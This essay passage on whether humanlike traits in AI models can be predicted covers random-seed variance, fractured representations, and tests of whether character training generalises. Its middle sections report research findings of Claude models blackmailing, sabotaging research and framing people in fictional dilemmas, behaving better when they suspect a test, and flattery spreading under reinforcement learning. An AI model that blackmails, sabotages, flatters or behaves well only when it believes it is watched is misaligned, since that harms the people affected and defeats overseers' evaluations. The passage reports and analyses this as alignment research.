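A single network's brain-likeness score may therefore reflect its random seed as well as its design, so Mehrer and colleagues recommend studying groups of networks. Human brains also differ from each other, so we can't judge whether 44% is low without knowing how similar they are on the same measure.

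Language models also drift apart during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in their seeds, using a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(word) × log [p(word) / q(word)]

If one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, and another gives each 0.5, the difference is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Identical predictions would give 0.

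Training went through four phases. At first all the models gave every word about the same probability. They then became more alike as they learned which words are common, and less alike as they began to use context. Finally the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. All of them kept getting better at predicting text, so models can come closer to human writing on average while moving away from each other. They agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up further apart than they had started.

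The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The trend with size is a reason to expect large models to depend less on the seed, but extrapolating it to models thousands of times larger isn't safe.

Other studies of seeds have found more agreement. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) examined 50 training runs across the same five sizes in *PolyPythias* and found that training was mostly very consistent, apart from a few outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes large-scale structures that recurred with every seed, along with smaller differences that the researchers could not explain. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), networks trained from three seeds had almost the same pattern of similarity among their layers, with a correlation of about 0.995. But that measure only compares layers within one network, so two networks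 could match on it and still represent particular words differently.

These results are compatible if chance mainly affects detail. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for example, researchers trained models on artificial strings of symbols before ordinary text, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The method consistently raised the average score, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the method harmed grammar or that it helped.

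AI companies rarely train their largest models more than once because each run costs so much. They can measure the effect of chance on small models, but they usually have no direct way to tell how unusual a leading model's result is.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

How a network learns can matter even more than its seed. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 images as parents of the next generation. Users had no set target and followed whatever interested them. A small network drew each image by taking in the position of each point and returning its colour.

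Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same structure as the bred network that drew the skull, gave it random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the picture. The two skulls looked identical. The researchers also drew a picture of each unit's response to every point in the image. In the bred network, symmetry appeared early, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the responses were disorderly and became symmetrical only in the final layer.

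In a much simpler case, two programs can draw the same image but respond differently when one coefficient changes. Suppose the first program sets the brightness at horizontal position x to wx², with w = 1, so the brightness is 4 at both x = −2 and x = 2. The second program uses ax² for the left half and bx² for the right, with a = b = 1, and draws the same image. Raising w to 1.5 increases the brightness at both points to 6. Raising a to 1.5 brightens only the left half, because the second program stores a separate coefficient for each half.

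Something similar happened with the skulls. Changing one weight in the bred network could resize the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network produced only meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it splits a single idea into unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

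Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but every time it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it got 10. Newer models show fewer such failures. Kumar and colleagues reply that a network can behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, as the skull example shows. That is true, but it means only internal evidence can test their hypothesis. Some of that evidence counts against the most general form of the hypothesis. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the year of a journal volume, it used the same internal feature to add 6 and 9 as it did in ordinary sums.

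The comparison also involved very small networks that each produced only one picture. The bred network may be tidy because people favoured networks that changed in ways they found meaningful. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how common fracture is in large models, but strong evidence that nobody can infer a network's internal organisation from its behaviour alone, even after seeing every output it can produce. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two networks with identical outputs may behave differently when someone intervenes in them, as these did when the researchers altered their weights.

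### Does a trained character carry over?

Developers try to give an assistant a good character through post-training, but they cannot train it for every situation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carried over to new situations. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three fictional dilemmas.

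| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of that kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour in nearly identical situations did surprisingly little. Training it on thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas faced by the AI, and used about 1/28 as much material. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

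After seeing this, Kutasov and colleagues expected that documents explaining Claude's principles would also help, and they did. Together with stories about AIs behaving well, the documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This was a modest success at prediction, since their idea about why one method worked led them to another that worked. They admit that they do not fully understand the results, which limits how well they can predict what will happen in new settings.

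Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training to find a few that generalised. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

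Training can also change behavior that developers didn't mean to change, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, says that stronger models are more vulnerable to this. The effects of training may therefore spread less or more widely than developers want.

Tests can also mislead them, as when Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the blackmail scenario was fake. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a similar result on Anthropic's alignment tests, where the model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% after researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests.

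A trait can also fade from a model's behaviour faster than from its internal activity. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of language models, each of which learned from the one before. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. Over the same period, an internal measure of the trait, on a scale where the original model scored 100, fell by only 11 to 18 points. A developer who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how fast the trait was disappearing.

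### What people can already predict

Some humanlike features recur so reliably that we can safely predict them. A network that learns from natural photographs will almost certainly develop edge detectors, whatever its random seed, and one that learns from pictures and text will probably share many of our broad categories. In the experiments with seeds, category averages agreed far better across seeds than individual pictures did, which supports the prediction about categories.

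Researchers can also predict the effect of some changes to the training data. For example, training an image classifier on repainted pictures made it rely more on shape.

Researchers could also train small models of several sizes, measure one kind of humanlikeness in each, and extend the trend to larger models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had similarly predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The method can fail if the trend changes direction, as happened when image classifiers became more accurate but worse at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons. Each kind of humanlikeness also needs its own curve.

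Traits that change during reinforcement learning may become easier to forecast too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A simple calculation shows why such measurements would be useful. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and training makes each flattering answer twice as likely to be repeated as any other. After one round, the share of flattering answers is

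(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

After five rounds it is about 78%. Real training is much messier, but a developer who measured the pressure early could see the trend before flattery became the norm.

### Unknown or unknowable?

These experiments don't show that humanness is impossible to predict in principle. Training is a calculation, and if engineers repeat it exactly, with the same seed, data and order of operations, they get the same network. The result is therefore fixed in advance, even if nobody can work it out without running the calculation. For some systems, the only way to discover every detail may be to build them. But nobody has proved this for the traits people care about most, and forecasting a general trait doesn't require knowing every detail. Meteorologists can predict that July will be wetter than March in Manila next year, even though they can't say whether it will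 rain on a given day.

Much of the present ignorance comes from a lack of theory. *piramid progress and plans* describes a theory that predicts, before training, which examples a simple kind of network will get right or wrong together. Its developers want to extend it to networks that learn their own internal features, as language models do. The theory may not work for large networks, but its success with a simple one shows that people can predict at least some of what training will produce.

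In other cases researchers could not check a forecast even after training, because they lack a good test. They have no agreed way to measure how fractured a large model's representations are. They also have no agreed way to tell whether a system has experiences, and they may never have one. Written reasoning, one source of evidence about how a model thinks, is also becoming less useful. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

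Even with perfect theory and tests, developers could not fully predict how humanlike a system will become if it keeps learning after its release. It will be shaped partly by what people ask of it and teach it, which developers cannot know beforehand.

### A practical timetable

Before training, developers could forecast:

- which broad categories and simple features the system will share with people, given its data
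- how much human writing and human feedback will shape it, and what its reward function will favour
- how one stated kind of likeness will change with size, based on several smaller models
- how much that likeness varies by chance, based on small models with different seeds

During training, they could check:

- whether the likeness is following the forecast at each saved stage
- which traits reinforcement learning is making more common, and how fast
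- whether internal signs of a trait agree with what the system says and does
- whether good behaviour extends to situations unlike those in the training data, after correcting for signs that the system recognises a test

Only afterwards could they learn:

- how the finished system behaves over months of real work, with people who are not testing it
- which weaknesses appear once many people are looking for them
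- how its character changes if it keeps a memory or goes on learning
- whether the forecasts they wrote down before training were right
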